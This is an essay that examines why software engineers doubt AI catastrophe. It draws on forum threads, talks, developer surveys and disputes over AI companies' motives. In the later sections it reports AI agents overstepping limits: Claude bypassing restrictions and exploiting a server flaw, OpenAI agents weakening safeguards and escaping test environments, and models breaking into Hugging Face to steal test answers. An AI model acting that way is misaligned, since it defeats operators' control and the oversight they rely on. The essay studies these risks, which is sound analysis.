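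Several people on Slashdot asked why the companies didn't stop building AI if they believed their own warnings. Others answered that no company would leave the money to its rivals, and that Russia and China would carry on regardless. If so, continuing to build AI is weak evidence that the executives are insincere, although it is still a reason to be angry with them.

About ten of the 34 Hacker News comments suggested a commercial reason for Anthropic's warning or for the restriction. "Almost like they have an incentive to exaggerate," one person wrote. Two others wondered whether Anthropic was holding Mythos back because it was too expensive to run, but both allowed that the safety reason could be real as well. Another thought the announcement might be marketing, but called it an incredible advance "even if it is half true."

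Some commenters objected to who would benefit. In the top comment on *Project Glasswing* when it had 546 points, a user complained that Anthropic was choosing the winners and favouring large companies, and said the public would be better off if everyone had Mythos. Another commenter feared AI's power as much as they doubted Anthropic, worrying that if some models really were too dangerous to release, the companies with access would use them to damage their competitors.

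The same suspicions came up again in July 2026 over "Pacing the Frontier", a letter in which staff at AI companies asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI down if necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). O'Callahan, a self-described hacker who signed the letter, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that certain people always suspect a plot to capture regulators or hype products. He considered every signatory he knew to be sincere. He suspected that the objections came partly from fear, since it would be disturbing if people really believed things were this serious, but he was guessing at the critics' motives, just as those who allege hype are guessing at the signatories' motives.

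Objections to the speakers' qualifications, as opposed to their honesty, were rarer. One person on Slashdot blamed "high IQ idiots who think everything is an existential threat". Another put "leaders" and "experts" in scare quotes. A Hacker News commenter objected that Anthropic's claims about Mythos rested on its own research, "uncorroborated by any outside source". That objection is more useful, because independent tests could answer it. Hardly anyone in either thread openly claimed that software engineers were better judges of the risk than AI researchers.

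### Commenters who accept the risk

Many of the Slashdot commenters did take the danger seriously. One wrote, "Whether you think it is 10% or 0.001%, it is non-zero," compared AI to nuclear weapons, and concluded that even a remote threat to humanity should be treated as a near certainty. That doesn't follow, because a 0.001 per cent chance may deserve some attention, but not as much as a 10 per cent chance. Another commenter imagined people handing all skilled work to robots and then starving when a solar flare disabled the robots.

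One commenter, who claimed to work on "these kinds of systems", was both doubtful and worried. The commenter thought that language models have no goals of their own and cannot turn themselves into something that does, but expected somebody, probably in a military laboratory, to build a self-evolving system and join it to a language model in perhaps five to twenty years. Some signatories of the 2023 statement also had mixed feelings. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security technologist Schneier (2023) thought catastrophic risk was worth worrying about but expected to see new dangers coming long before they arrived. He resolved not to sign group statements again.

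Those who accepted the warning about Mythos mostly accepted a risk narrower than extinction. One Hacker News commenter thought society was about to "pay a steep price" for the software industry's carelessness, and the developer Willison expected a reckoning across the industry. By contrast, the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" were concerned with the pace of AI development in general. On the first day, akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) saved a copy of the list with 1,134 named or anonymous entries. Only 70 signatories left a public comment, so the reasons of the other 1,064 are unknown.

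### From 2023 to 2026

The blunt claim that language models are too primitive to matter was common on Slashdot in 2023 and almost absent from the early Hacker News comments in 2026. One Hacker News commenter mocked it, writing "but people here had told me llms just predict the next word". Those who still doubted Mythos tended to say that Anthropic was exaggerating, not that a language model could never do what the company described. Suspicion of motives was strong in both years.

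Engineers may have moved from doubting the technology to doubting the companies as AI has improved, but two threads are too little evidence to establish this. The threads come from different sites and discuss different warnings. Programmers know that software is full of security flaws, so they find it much easier to believe in a model that finds thousands of them than in one that ends humanity. If the 2026 announcement had been about extinction, engineers might have repeated the old arguments about factories and autocomplete.

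People who never doubted AI risk also change how they talk about it. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, an analysis of LessWrong, a forum where many members have long worried about existential risk, found that discussion shifted towards more tangible dangers after ChatGPT came out. Most forum writers covered the whole range of risks, so the shift did not come from one group replacing another. Similarly, when engineers change what they write, they may be responding to the latest news more than changing their minds.

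### How far to trust the comments

People choose whether to comment on a story, and some comment far more than others. In the data that Qi and colleagues collected, 249 people wrote 1,227 comments in a forum for arguments about AI, almost five each, while the average in Reddit's main technology forum was 1.3. The same person wrote one of the 34 Hacker News comments accusing Anthropic of scare tactics and another comment disputing that Mythos was dangerous. Nobody checks commenters' occupations, so the one who claimed to build AI systems may do so, or may be a student or work in another field.

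Votes affect which comments readers notice, and different audiences vote for different things. Several Slashdot comments with the top score of five accepted some danger from AI, including the ones about the cult, the box and nuclear weapons, while the comment explaining the executives' two motives scored two. On LessWrong, gabrielrecc described using an AI model to sort readers' comments on New York Times stories about AI. For one story, the theme with the most votes was alarm about human survival. A reader who looked only at the top comments on Slashdot or that story could conclude that nearly everyone was worried.

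A Hacker News moderator who posts as dang has argued that one to three unpleasant comments can be enough to settle someone's impression of the whole site. One person cited a vile reply as proof of how mean Hacker News was, but the reply had come from Twitter. Engineers' reputation as scoffers could have grown in the same way, from a few memorable jokes.

Jokes are also hard to interpret. Baltes and colleagues marked 155 of their 978 coded posts as sarcastic. Even a serious comment may not give the reason that matters most to its author. Hanne, the ferry company's engineer, doubts catastrophe mainly because she thinks someone could switch a dangerous system off. Explaining that would take her several paragraphs, and strangers would argue with every one. If she saw the news about Mythos on her phone while waiting for a bus, she might type "Nice advert", and a researcher would record that she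 doubts the risk because she distrusts AI companies.

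## The view that doubt comes from experience of building software

Forum comments are usually too short to show whether the writer knows something that other people don't. Some practitioners have explained their doubts at length in talks and essays under their own names, and these make the best case that engineers doubt the risk because of what they have learned from working in the field.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave one of the best-known sceptical talks, *Superintelligence* (2016), at a conference in Zagreb. Gray (2017), replying for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, summarised him as wanting people to be sceptical of the usual assumptions about AI risk and doubly sceptical of the extreme claims that follow from them. The talk still circulates, and the blog Boing Boing summarised it in June 2026 under the headline *Is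 the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* Bryan Cantrill, who co-founded the computer maker Oxide, gave a similar talk, *Intelligence is not Enough* (2023).

Four arguments in these talks draw on experience of building and running software: real systems need constant upkeep, tools that make mistakes every day are unlikely to take over, intelligence doesn't remove practical bottlenecks, and people can switch a program off. Cegłowski also spends much of his time on the believers, comparing them to a cult whose arguments seem unanswerable but whose members wear funny robes. That argument doesn't require any experience with software.

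Sometimes experience leaves people unable to see the danger, without giving them an argument against it. The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote *Existential Risk?* (2023) a week after the Statement on AI Risk came out, and admitted that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He worried about bias, job losses and the concentration of power. He also said that he respected Hinton and Bengio, and planned to talk to people who might explain the risk to him.

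It is reassuring when a structural engineer can't see how a bridge could fall, because the profession knows most of the ways bridges fall. Software developers, however, regularly fail to foresee how attackers will break into programs they wrote themselves. Ng's difficulty in seeing how AI could cause extinction is some evidence that there is no obvious route to it, but much weaker evidence that there is no route at all.

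### Systems that need constant upkeep

Programs rarely run for long without maintenance. A disk fills up, a security certificate expires or a supplier changes the format of a file, and someone has to fix it. AI systems need the same kind of work, as well as electricity, cooling and spare parts. An engineer who has spent years fixing such failures may doubt that an AI could get rid of people and keep running by itself.

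The software engineer Diomidis Spinellis makes a related point in a satirical essay, *Vibe coding toward the incident horizon* (2026). He expects programming to "mutate into ten other jobs that still require engineers", because AI will generate bugs and security holes along with the code. The essay isn't about extinction.

The argument from upkeep has the same weakness as the Slashdot objection about factories, because people would still be doing the repairs during a gradual loss of control. AI is also starting to do some of the upkeep. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) mentions a case in which Anthropic's model Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The argument holds up better for hardware than for software, because someone still has to replace a burnt-out power supply by hand.

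Cegłowski bases another argument on the unreliability of software, which he calls the argument from Slavic pessimism. "We can't even build a secure webcam," he said, so he doubted that anyone could program ethics into a machine that keeps redesigning itself and get it right the first time. He counts this among his reasons for doubting the risk, but it sounds more like a reason to worry, and it supports Carlsmith's third claim, about how hard it is to build safe systems.

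Most engineering flaws don't stop a system from working, so bad engineering is little reassurance about AI. An insecure webcam, for example, still records video. Eight days before Cegłowski's talk, attackers used a huge number of insecure cameras and other household devices to make Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for hours.

### Tools that make mistakes every day

An engineer who has spent an afternoon correcting an AI's code may find it hard to fear that AI. A serious argument supports this feeling. Taking control from humanity would presumably take many steps, and people would be trying to stop it. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting 100 steps right in a row, so it would probably fail early, and people would notice.

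Developers see many mistakes in AI output. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), 84 per cent of respondents used AI tools or planned to, but 46 per cent did not trust the accuracy of the output, up from 31 per cent a year earlier. The share who did trust it was 33 per cent according to Tech.co's *Survey: Developers Are Using AI More… But Trusting It Less* and 29 per cent according to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). The most common frustration was with answers that were "almost right, but not quite", and 66 per cent said they were spending more time fixing such code.

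Stack Overflow notes that the 2025 survey added a neutral answer to the question about trust. Some people who would otherwise have said they trusted AI probably chose it, so the fall in trust may look larger than it was. But the neutral answer should also have attracted some people who would otherwise have said they distrusted AI, and the share who said they did still rose.

The 2026 survey asked about trust differently. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 14,304 people answered the question:

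| How far respondents trust AI output at work | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow's trust figures for 2025 (31 per cent) and 2026 (87 per cent) aren't comparable, though it calls the difference a huge increase. The 2026 figure combines all the answers that express some trust. A developer who checks every line could have answered "distrust" in 2025 and "when I can easily verify it" in 2026 without changing their mind. Use of AI tools has stayed high, with 83 per cent of respondents using at least one at work, according to Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026).

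These surveys show that developers have good reason to check what AI gives them, but not that they think AI is harmless. Only 20 per cent use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Some of the others may avoid this because they know how much damage AI could do there.

In his 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that people who see a machine perform a task often wrongly assume it has the broader competence a person would need for it. Someone who can label a photograph of people playing Frisbee also knows that a Frisbee isn't food, but a program that labels the photograph may not. Brooks was warning against overestimating AI. The same reasoning should also make engineers wary of underestimating it, because a model that fails a child's puzzle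 may still be very good at finding security flaws.

The bigger problem with arguing from AI's mistakes is that the evidence can go out of date within months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finish the work that the company's own researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between March and October the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. An engineer who said that agents nearly always fail at a day's work would have been roughly right in March but wrong by October.

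OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models may explain only part of the rise. Success also varied widely by task, from 79 per cent for watching training runs for problems to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. It was also lower than tests of AI might have suggested. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could complete half of tasks that took people about 110 minutes. If that length had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about twelve hours by October 2026, but OpenAI's agents were still failing at slightly more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. The two sets of tasks are different, but the gap supports the engineers' suspicion that real work is messier than a test.

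Engineers who complain about an AI's mistakes may still depend on it. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers criticised their agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". But when OpenAI surveyed 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 per cent of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents.

This argument has weakened the most of the four. Agents can check their own work and try again, so the calculation about 100 steps in a row doesn't apply when they notice their errors. Unreliability also does little to prevent misuse, because a person looking for a way to attack a water company can discard 99 useless answers and use the hundredth.

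### What intelligence cannot speed up

Cantrill's talk describes what happens when very capable people try to build something. Oxide designed its own server computers, and the main processor would not start. It waited 1.25 seconds, then began the startup again. The team improved a power supply that was already good and soldered tiny wires to pins that should not have mattered. After weeks, they found that a part made by another company was setting the correct voltage but failing to send the message that confirmed it, although the processor maker's own testing tool had shown that the power was fine.

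Another fault came from a network card that worked only if the computer reset it twice. Ordinary computers had always done so, apparently because of a much older device, and the card's maker confirmed that its cards had needed this for 19 years. When data kept getting corrupted, someone with less expertise than the rest noticed that the bad addresses looked alike.

Cantrill concludes that intelligence alone doesn't solve such problems. The documentation was wrong, the fixes should not have worked, and the team needed resilience, teamwork and curiosity to find them. He thinks an AI trying to kill everyone would have to engineer weapons, which would be harder than building a server, and do it without a body. Jim Nielsen endorsed the argument in his blog post *Notes from Bryan Cantrill’s “Intelligence is not Enough”*, adding that the team's solutions went against all the available reasoning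 and documentation.

This is domain knowledge, because someone who had only read about computers would not know how often the manual is wrong. But Cantrill goes further and says that AI lacks the willpower and drive to engineer on its own. Debugging requires forming and testing new guesses after many have failed, and a program can do that without having a character. Computers are also well suited to noticing that a set of numbers look alike. The physical part of the argument is stronger, since somebody had to solder those wires, although an AI with money could pay people to do it.

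Cegłowski illustrates the point about bottlenecks with *Gilligan's Island*, an old American television comedy whose castaways include a brilliant professor but never manage to build a boat. He says that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on an island, would need centuries to make a microchip, because the ability to make one is spread across a whole civilisation. This is a good reply to anyone who imagines AI as a lone genius cut off from the world. But companies use AI inside that civilisation, with access to its suppliers, records and staff.

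He also recalls that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat the emus in the 1930s, so the cleverer side doesn't always win. This is true, but the mainland emus had a whole continent to move around in. Settlers and sealers had wiped out the smaller emus of King Island and Kangaroo Island a century earlier, mostly by hunting them for food.

The scholarly version of the case is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal without escaping human control. They treat inventing AI methods, building products and adopting those products as separate stages. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to rearrange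 their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, which would leave time to find and correct them. Brooks had similarly argued in 2017 that new robots and AI systems nearly always take much longer to spread than people expect.

Developers' habits partly fit this view. Most now use AI, but few let it run live systems. AI companies are the exception. The Rundown AI reports that agents at OpenAI were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, after an elevenfold increase. If a loss of control began inside a company that trains AI, slow adoption in hospitals and factories would do little to prevent it.

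The bottlenecks matter most for the theory that AI will improve itself at runaway speed. Cegłowski opens his talk with the physicists who checked, before the first atomic test, whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They could trust their answer because they understood the physics. Nobody understands AI that well, but the technologist Ramez Naam attempts a comparable calculation in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

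In a simple model, each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement *r* times as large. The total from one initial improvement is then 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) when *r* is less than 1 and grows without limit when *r* is 1 or more. If the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak for growth without limit, *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the feedback adds only 11 to 25 per cent to the progress that would have happened anyway. Naam thinks the loop is weak partly because returns diminish and keeping up the present pace takes more and more resources.

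Newer evidence suggests that the feedback may be stronger. According to The Rundown AI, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and that AI assistance probably explained most of the difference. In the simple model, an *r* of just under 0.5 would produce that speed-up, which is well above Naam's estimate but below the level needed for a runaway. But METR did not run a controlled experiment, and the gains may not carry over to research with vaguer goals. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure, which makes such questions harder to settle.

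Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. He also expects progress to be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. If he is right, AI will not go from useful to unstoppable in a few weeks, but Carlsmith's six claims are mostly unaffected. The argument from bottlenecks is still a reason to expect more warning, and it reasonably supports doubt about a catastrophe in the next three years.

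### Permissions and the off switch

Engineers know that a program can do only what its environment allows. It runs on a machine that somebody owns, and it needs accounts and passwords to reach other systems. An operator can revoke those passwords, block the network connection or cut the power. An engineer who does such things every week may find the idea of a program that nobody could stop far-fetched.

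In 2016 Cegłowski said that an AI would at first be "sitting on a server somewhere, lacking agency in the world", and would have to talk people into helping it. Since then people have given AI systems that agency because it makes them more useful for tasks such as fixing a program. Stack Overflow reports that 59 per cent of developers in a small poll in April 2026 used AI agents, compared with 31 per cent in its 2025 survey.

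Narayanan and Kapoor make a better version of the argument, which doesn't depend on keeping AI confined. They want people to limit each system's permissions, monitor what it does, and build in automatic shutoffs, as engineers already do with other software that might fail. None of these measures requires the AI to have good values. They also doubt that anyone would put a system in charge of something important before it had proved reliable at less important tasks.

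Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes some real cases that test this view. Claude took actions its developers had not intended on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In some cases it bypassed restrictions on data, or used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. In others it submitted a sensitive form or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

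Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not finish a task as instructed, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Cantrill had named resilience among the human qualities that engineers need and programs lack. Claude's behaviour looked much like resilience, and it resulted in a security problem.

These incidents are much less serious than an AI seizing power. Claude was trying to finish ordinary jobs, and Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures. The company was also able to switch off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which is the kind of response engineers have in mind. But some of the restrictions had already failed by then. If a system treats restrictions as obstacles to its goal, its operators need restrictions without gaps, and Cegłowski was right that people seldom build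 those.

People need monitoring to know when to use an off switch, and monitoring can fail too. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, according to EconoTimes. The outlet also reports that California has sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which agents allegedly escaped their testing environments.

The argument about permissions is stronger than the one about daily mistakes because it doesn't depend on AI being weak. It gives good reason to think that careful operators can contain many failures. But it assumes that operators will be careful, notice the problem in time, and be willing to give up whatever the system was doing for them.

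Hanne, the ferry company's engineer, doubts a catastrophe mainly because she could cancel an AI agent's access to the booking system in less than a minute. She is right about her own system. But suppose she notices the agent doing something odd on the first Friday of the school holidays, while it is rebooking 3,000 passengers after a storm cancelled the morning sailings. She tells her manager she wants to switch it off, and he asks whether it can wait until Monday.

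## The view that doubt comes from distrust of AI companies

Engineers hear many of the warnings about catastrophic AI risk from companies that sell AI. Many engineers also choose software for their employers, and they learn to read suppliers' announcements with suspicion. They may be just as suspicious when a supplier announces that its product might end the world.

The best argument for discounting AI companies' warnings of catastrophe is that a company that exaggerates claims engineers can test, such as a claim that its model finds security flaws, deserves less trust on the rest. Nobody can test a claim that AI might kill everyone within ten years. The executives need not be lying, since people who have staked their careers on a technology may honestly overrate its power.

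Critics also accuse the companies of using warnings of catastrophe to advertise their products, to win regulations that shut out rivals, and to distract from the harm AI already does.

Nobody seems to have measured how much software engineers trust AI companies' warnings. Stack Overflow's survey questions about trust are about the accuracy of AI output. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers whom they trusted to shape AI in the public interest, and found moderate trust in most Western technology companies but little in Facebook. They ran that survey before Anthropic was founded, and it covered researchers rather than software engineers.

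Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, blames the public's negative view of AI on "a crisis of trust" with causes going back decades (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). He says most people find even the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive. He has an interest in this explanation, because the obvious alternative is that warnings like his own caused the negative view.

### From GPT-2 to Mythos

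The suspicion has a history that many engineers remember. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave the reason as "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news, rather than a risk of extinction.

The digital-rights group EFF thought the risks deserved a debate but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Others accused the company of seeking publicity. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), an essay by a former OpenAI intern, discusses the accusation. The writer had worked on similar systems in 2016, when they rarely produced a plausible sentence, and was shocked by GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns.

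OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that the feared harms never appeared, probably in part because alternatives were already available. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI overestimated the danger, though other researchers were also cautious. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* mentions that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar model, GROVER, and also held back the large versions.

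When Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, critics recognized some of the people behind the GPT-2 announcement. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, points out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Amodei, his sister Daniela and Jack Clark had all worked on that announcement before they helped to found Anthropic. He calls the pattern "scare, hype, release". About two months after restricting Mythos, Anthropic added safeguards and sold it to anyone who would pay. By then, Marcus adds, the company's valuation had risen sharply.

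The sequence is equally consistent with a cynical plan and a sincere one. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in April that it would develop safeguards on a less dangerous model and then make models like Mythos widely available, which is much what a company that feared misuse would do.

Anthropic also offered far more evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack), while Anthropic's previous model produced two in several hundred attempts. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* that finding flaws was not a new ability, because Anthropic had already credited the previous model with finding more than 500 serious ones. The Firefox result suggests that the bigger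 change was in exploiting flaws, but that figure also comes from Anthropic.

### An engineer who checked

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, was able to check one of Anthropic's claims himself. Curl is a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, televisions and billions of other devices. In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos ran it on curl's code and sent him the results. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, his team confirmed one, of low severity. Three others were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

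Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that Mythos was much better at finding flaws than the AI tools he already used. Six months later, a scanning service run by Anthropic reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the curl team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. He thought the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities.

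This is better support for distrust than a general suspicion of executives, because Stenberg knows the code and tested the claim. He also does not dislike AI. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. But he notes that curl is only one project and has been checked unusually thoroughly. The earlier tools had already found the easier bugs, and by November his team had raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

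Stenberg was also dealing with the effects of AI that finds security flaws. In late May, he described a "tsunami" of security reports, arriving at twice the rate of 2025 and with better quality than ever before. Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, a record for the project, and his wife had begun to worry about his working hours. He distrusted Anthropic's account of its product but still took the wider danger seriously, and a survey that asked only whether he believed Anthropic would record the distrust but not the concern.

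The financial stakes grew later that year, when Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company raised a record $81.3 billion and was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares that day, according to Dina (2026), in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*. Employees' warnings and reassurances could therefore both affect their own wealth.

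Outsiders could not check everything investors heard before the listing. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's November estimate of how fast its models were improving. METR said that Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence, supposedly because it might help competitors. That reason may well be true, but engineers who cannot see the evidence have to rely on what Anthropic and METR say about it.

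### Warnings as advertising

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims but presents them as reasons for dread instead of hope. He was mainly complaining about critics. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta benefits if investors believe that its technology is extremely good at making people buy things, so a critic who warns that Meta has built a "mind-control ray" is repeating the company's sales pitch.

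AI companies seem to have gone further and written the criticism themselves. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies Vinsel's idea to extinction and suggests that people who predict ruin are often selling something. Techdirt's *If You're Going To Defend AI And Whine About Its Critics* argues that such predictions misrepresent what language models can do.

The charge fits some warnings better than others. A bank has a reason to buy access to Mythos if it hears that the model finds thousands of security flaws, but a warning of extinction gives it no obvious reason to buy. Such a warning may still impress investors, though it could also make them expect regulation. In September 2026, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk called for AI development to slow down. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, raises the possibility that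 these calls were hype to attract investment, but concedes that AI shares fell in the days around the warnings.

The idea of an AI catastrophe is also much older than the companies. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" from self-improving machines in 1965. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers.

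Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 essay in Prospect, that the industry has imposed the story of AI doom on everyone else. He also mentions Bostrom's book and Stephen Hawking's warnings, which makes it hard to believe that the industry invented the story. But a company can profit from an idea it did not invent. Altman's early warning may even have helped him recruit people for OpenAI, which was founded to make AI safe.

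If warning of extinction helped sales, more technology executives would presumably do it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips for training AI, said in 2023 that he had never worried about it. All three had products to sell, so their reassurances also deserve some skepticism.

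### Rules that shut out rivals

If a law required every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on safety testing, OpenAI could easily afford it, but a start-up with 15 employees would probably have to close. A large company could therefore gain from frightening politicians into passing the law. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would drive start-ups out of business. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, many of the industry's fiercest critics would agree that the warnings are self-serving, because they make the companies seem more valuable and powerful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company did not support SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, until it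 exempted all but the biggest developers. That is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, since a law that exempts them can't drive them out of business.

That answer is weaker for open models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer. They compete directly with the closed models Anthropic sells, so Anthropic would gain a lot from a rule against them. In July 2026, dozens of organisations signed a letter defending open models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed and Anthropic did not. Amodei insisted that his company had never called for a ban, and described less capable open models as "a public good". He still wanted tighter controls on what makes powerful models dangerous, including the supply of advanced chips to authoritarian governments. Such controls might well make the world safer, but they would also hold back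 Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

The industry as a whole shows little sign of wanting regulation. The business magazine Worth describes a political group that has raised around $125 million to campaign for looser AI rules. If companies were warning of catastrophe as part of a shared plan to bring in regulation, they would presumably fund campaigns for stricter rules instead.

Regulation has also hurt the companies that gave the warnings. The American government restricted several frontier models in the early summer of 2026. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic may not have foreseen this when it called Mythos dangerous, so the suspension is poor evidence of its motives. But it does show that a company that frightens a government to gain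 an advantage risks having its own models restricted.

### Attention to present harms

The third charge is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, whatever the speaker's motives. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a 2023 editorial in Nature that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Lennard thinks speculating about what executives believe is a waste of time. She argues that, whatever they believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid the harms people already know about. She finds the timing suspicious, because the September warnings came as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

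Swoboda and colleagues test this argument by asking, for each supposed effect of talk about extinction, whether the effect exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it distracts anyone. They point out that AI companies' own communications show strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage a brand. They also note that OpenAI's agreements limiting what people could say about the company discouraged discussion of every kind of harm, though a company that wanted people to talk about extinction instead would have had little reason to discourage that topic.

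Political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) of the University of Zurich tested the effect on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The participants were in the United States and Britain, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. Some read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or its benefits. The researchers then compared the groups' concerns.

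The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the charge, which assumes that people have a fixed amount of worry, so worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms. The researchers had also registered their plans in advance, so they could not pick the comparison that gave the neatest result.

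However, reading some headlines in a survey is very different from following three years of news coverage. People can also worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee with time for one inquiry has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the Zurich result is evidence against individuals being distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

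Even an engineer who accepts the distraction charge in full has a reason to doubt only the priority of extinction, not its probability.

### What the warnings have cost

Statements alone are weak evidence of sincerity, so people who defend the companies often point to what the companies or their staff have given up. The size of the sacrifice differs a good deal across four cases from 2026.

The people who signed the July letter "Pacing the Frontier" probably gave up the least by doing so. According to Nolan, more than 1,200 employees had signed by the day after publication, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic employees who signed were therefore agreeing with their chief executive. The letter did not ask any company to slow down, so a sceptic could say that it let people look responsible without giving anything up. The incident that prompted the letter is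 harder to dismiss. Two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another company, to steal the answers to a test. Hugging Face detected the break-in by itself and reported it before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, so this evidence of danger did not rest on an AI company's word about its own product.

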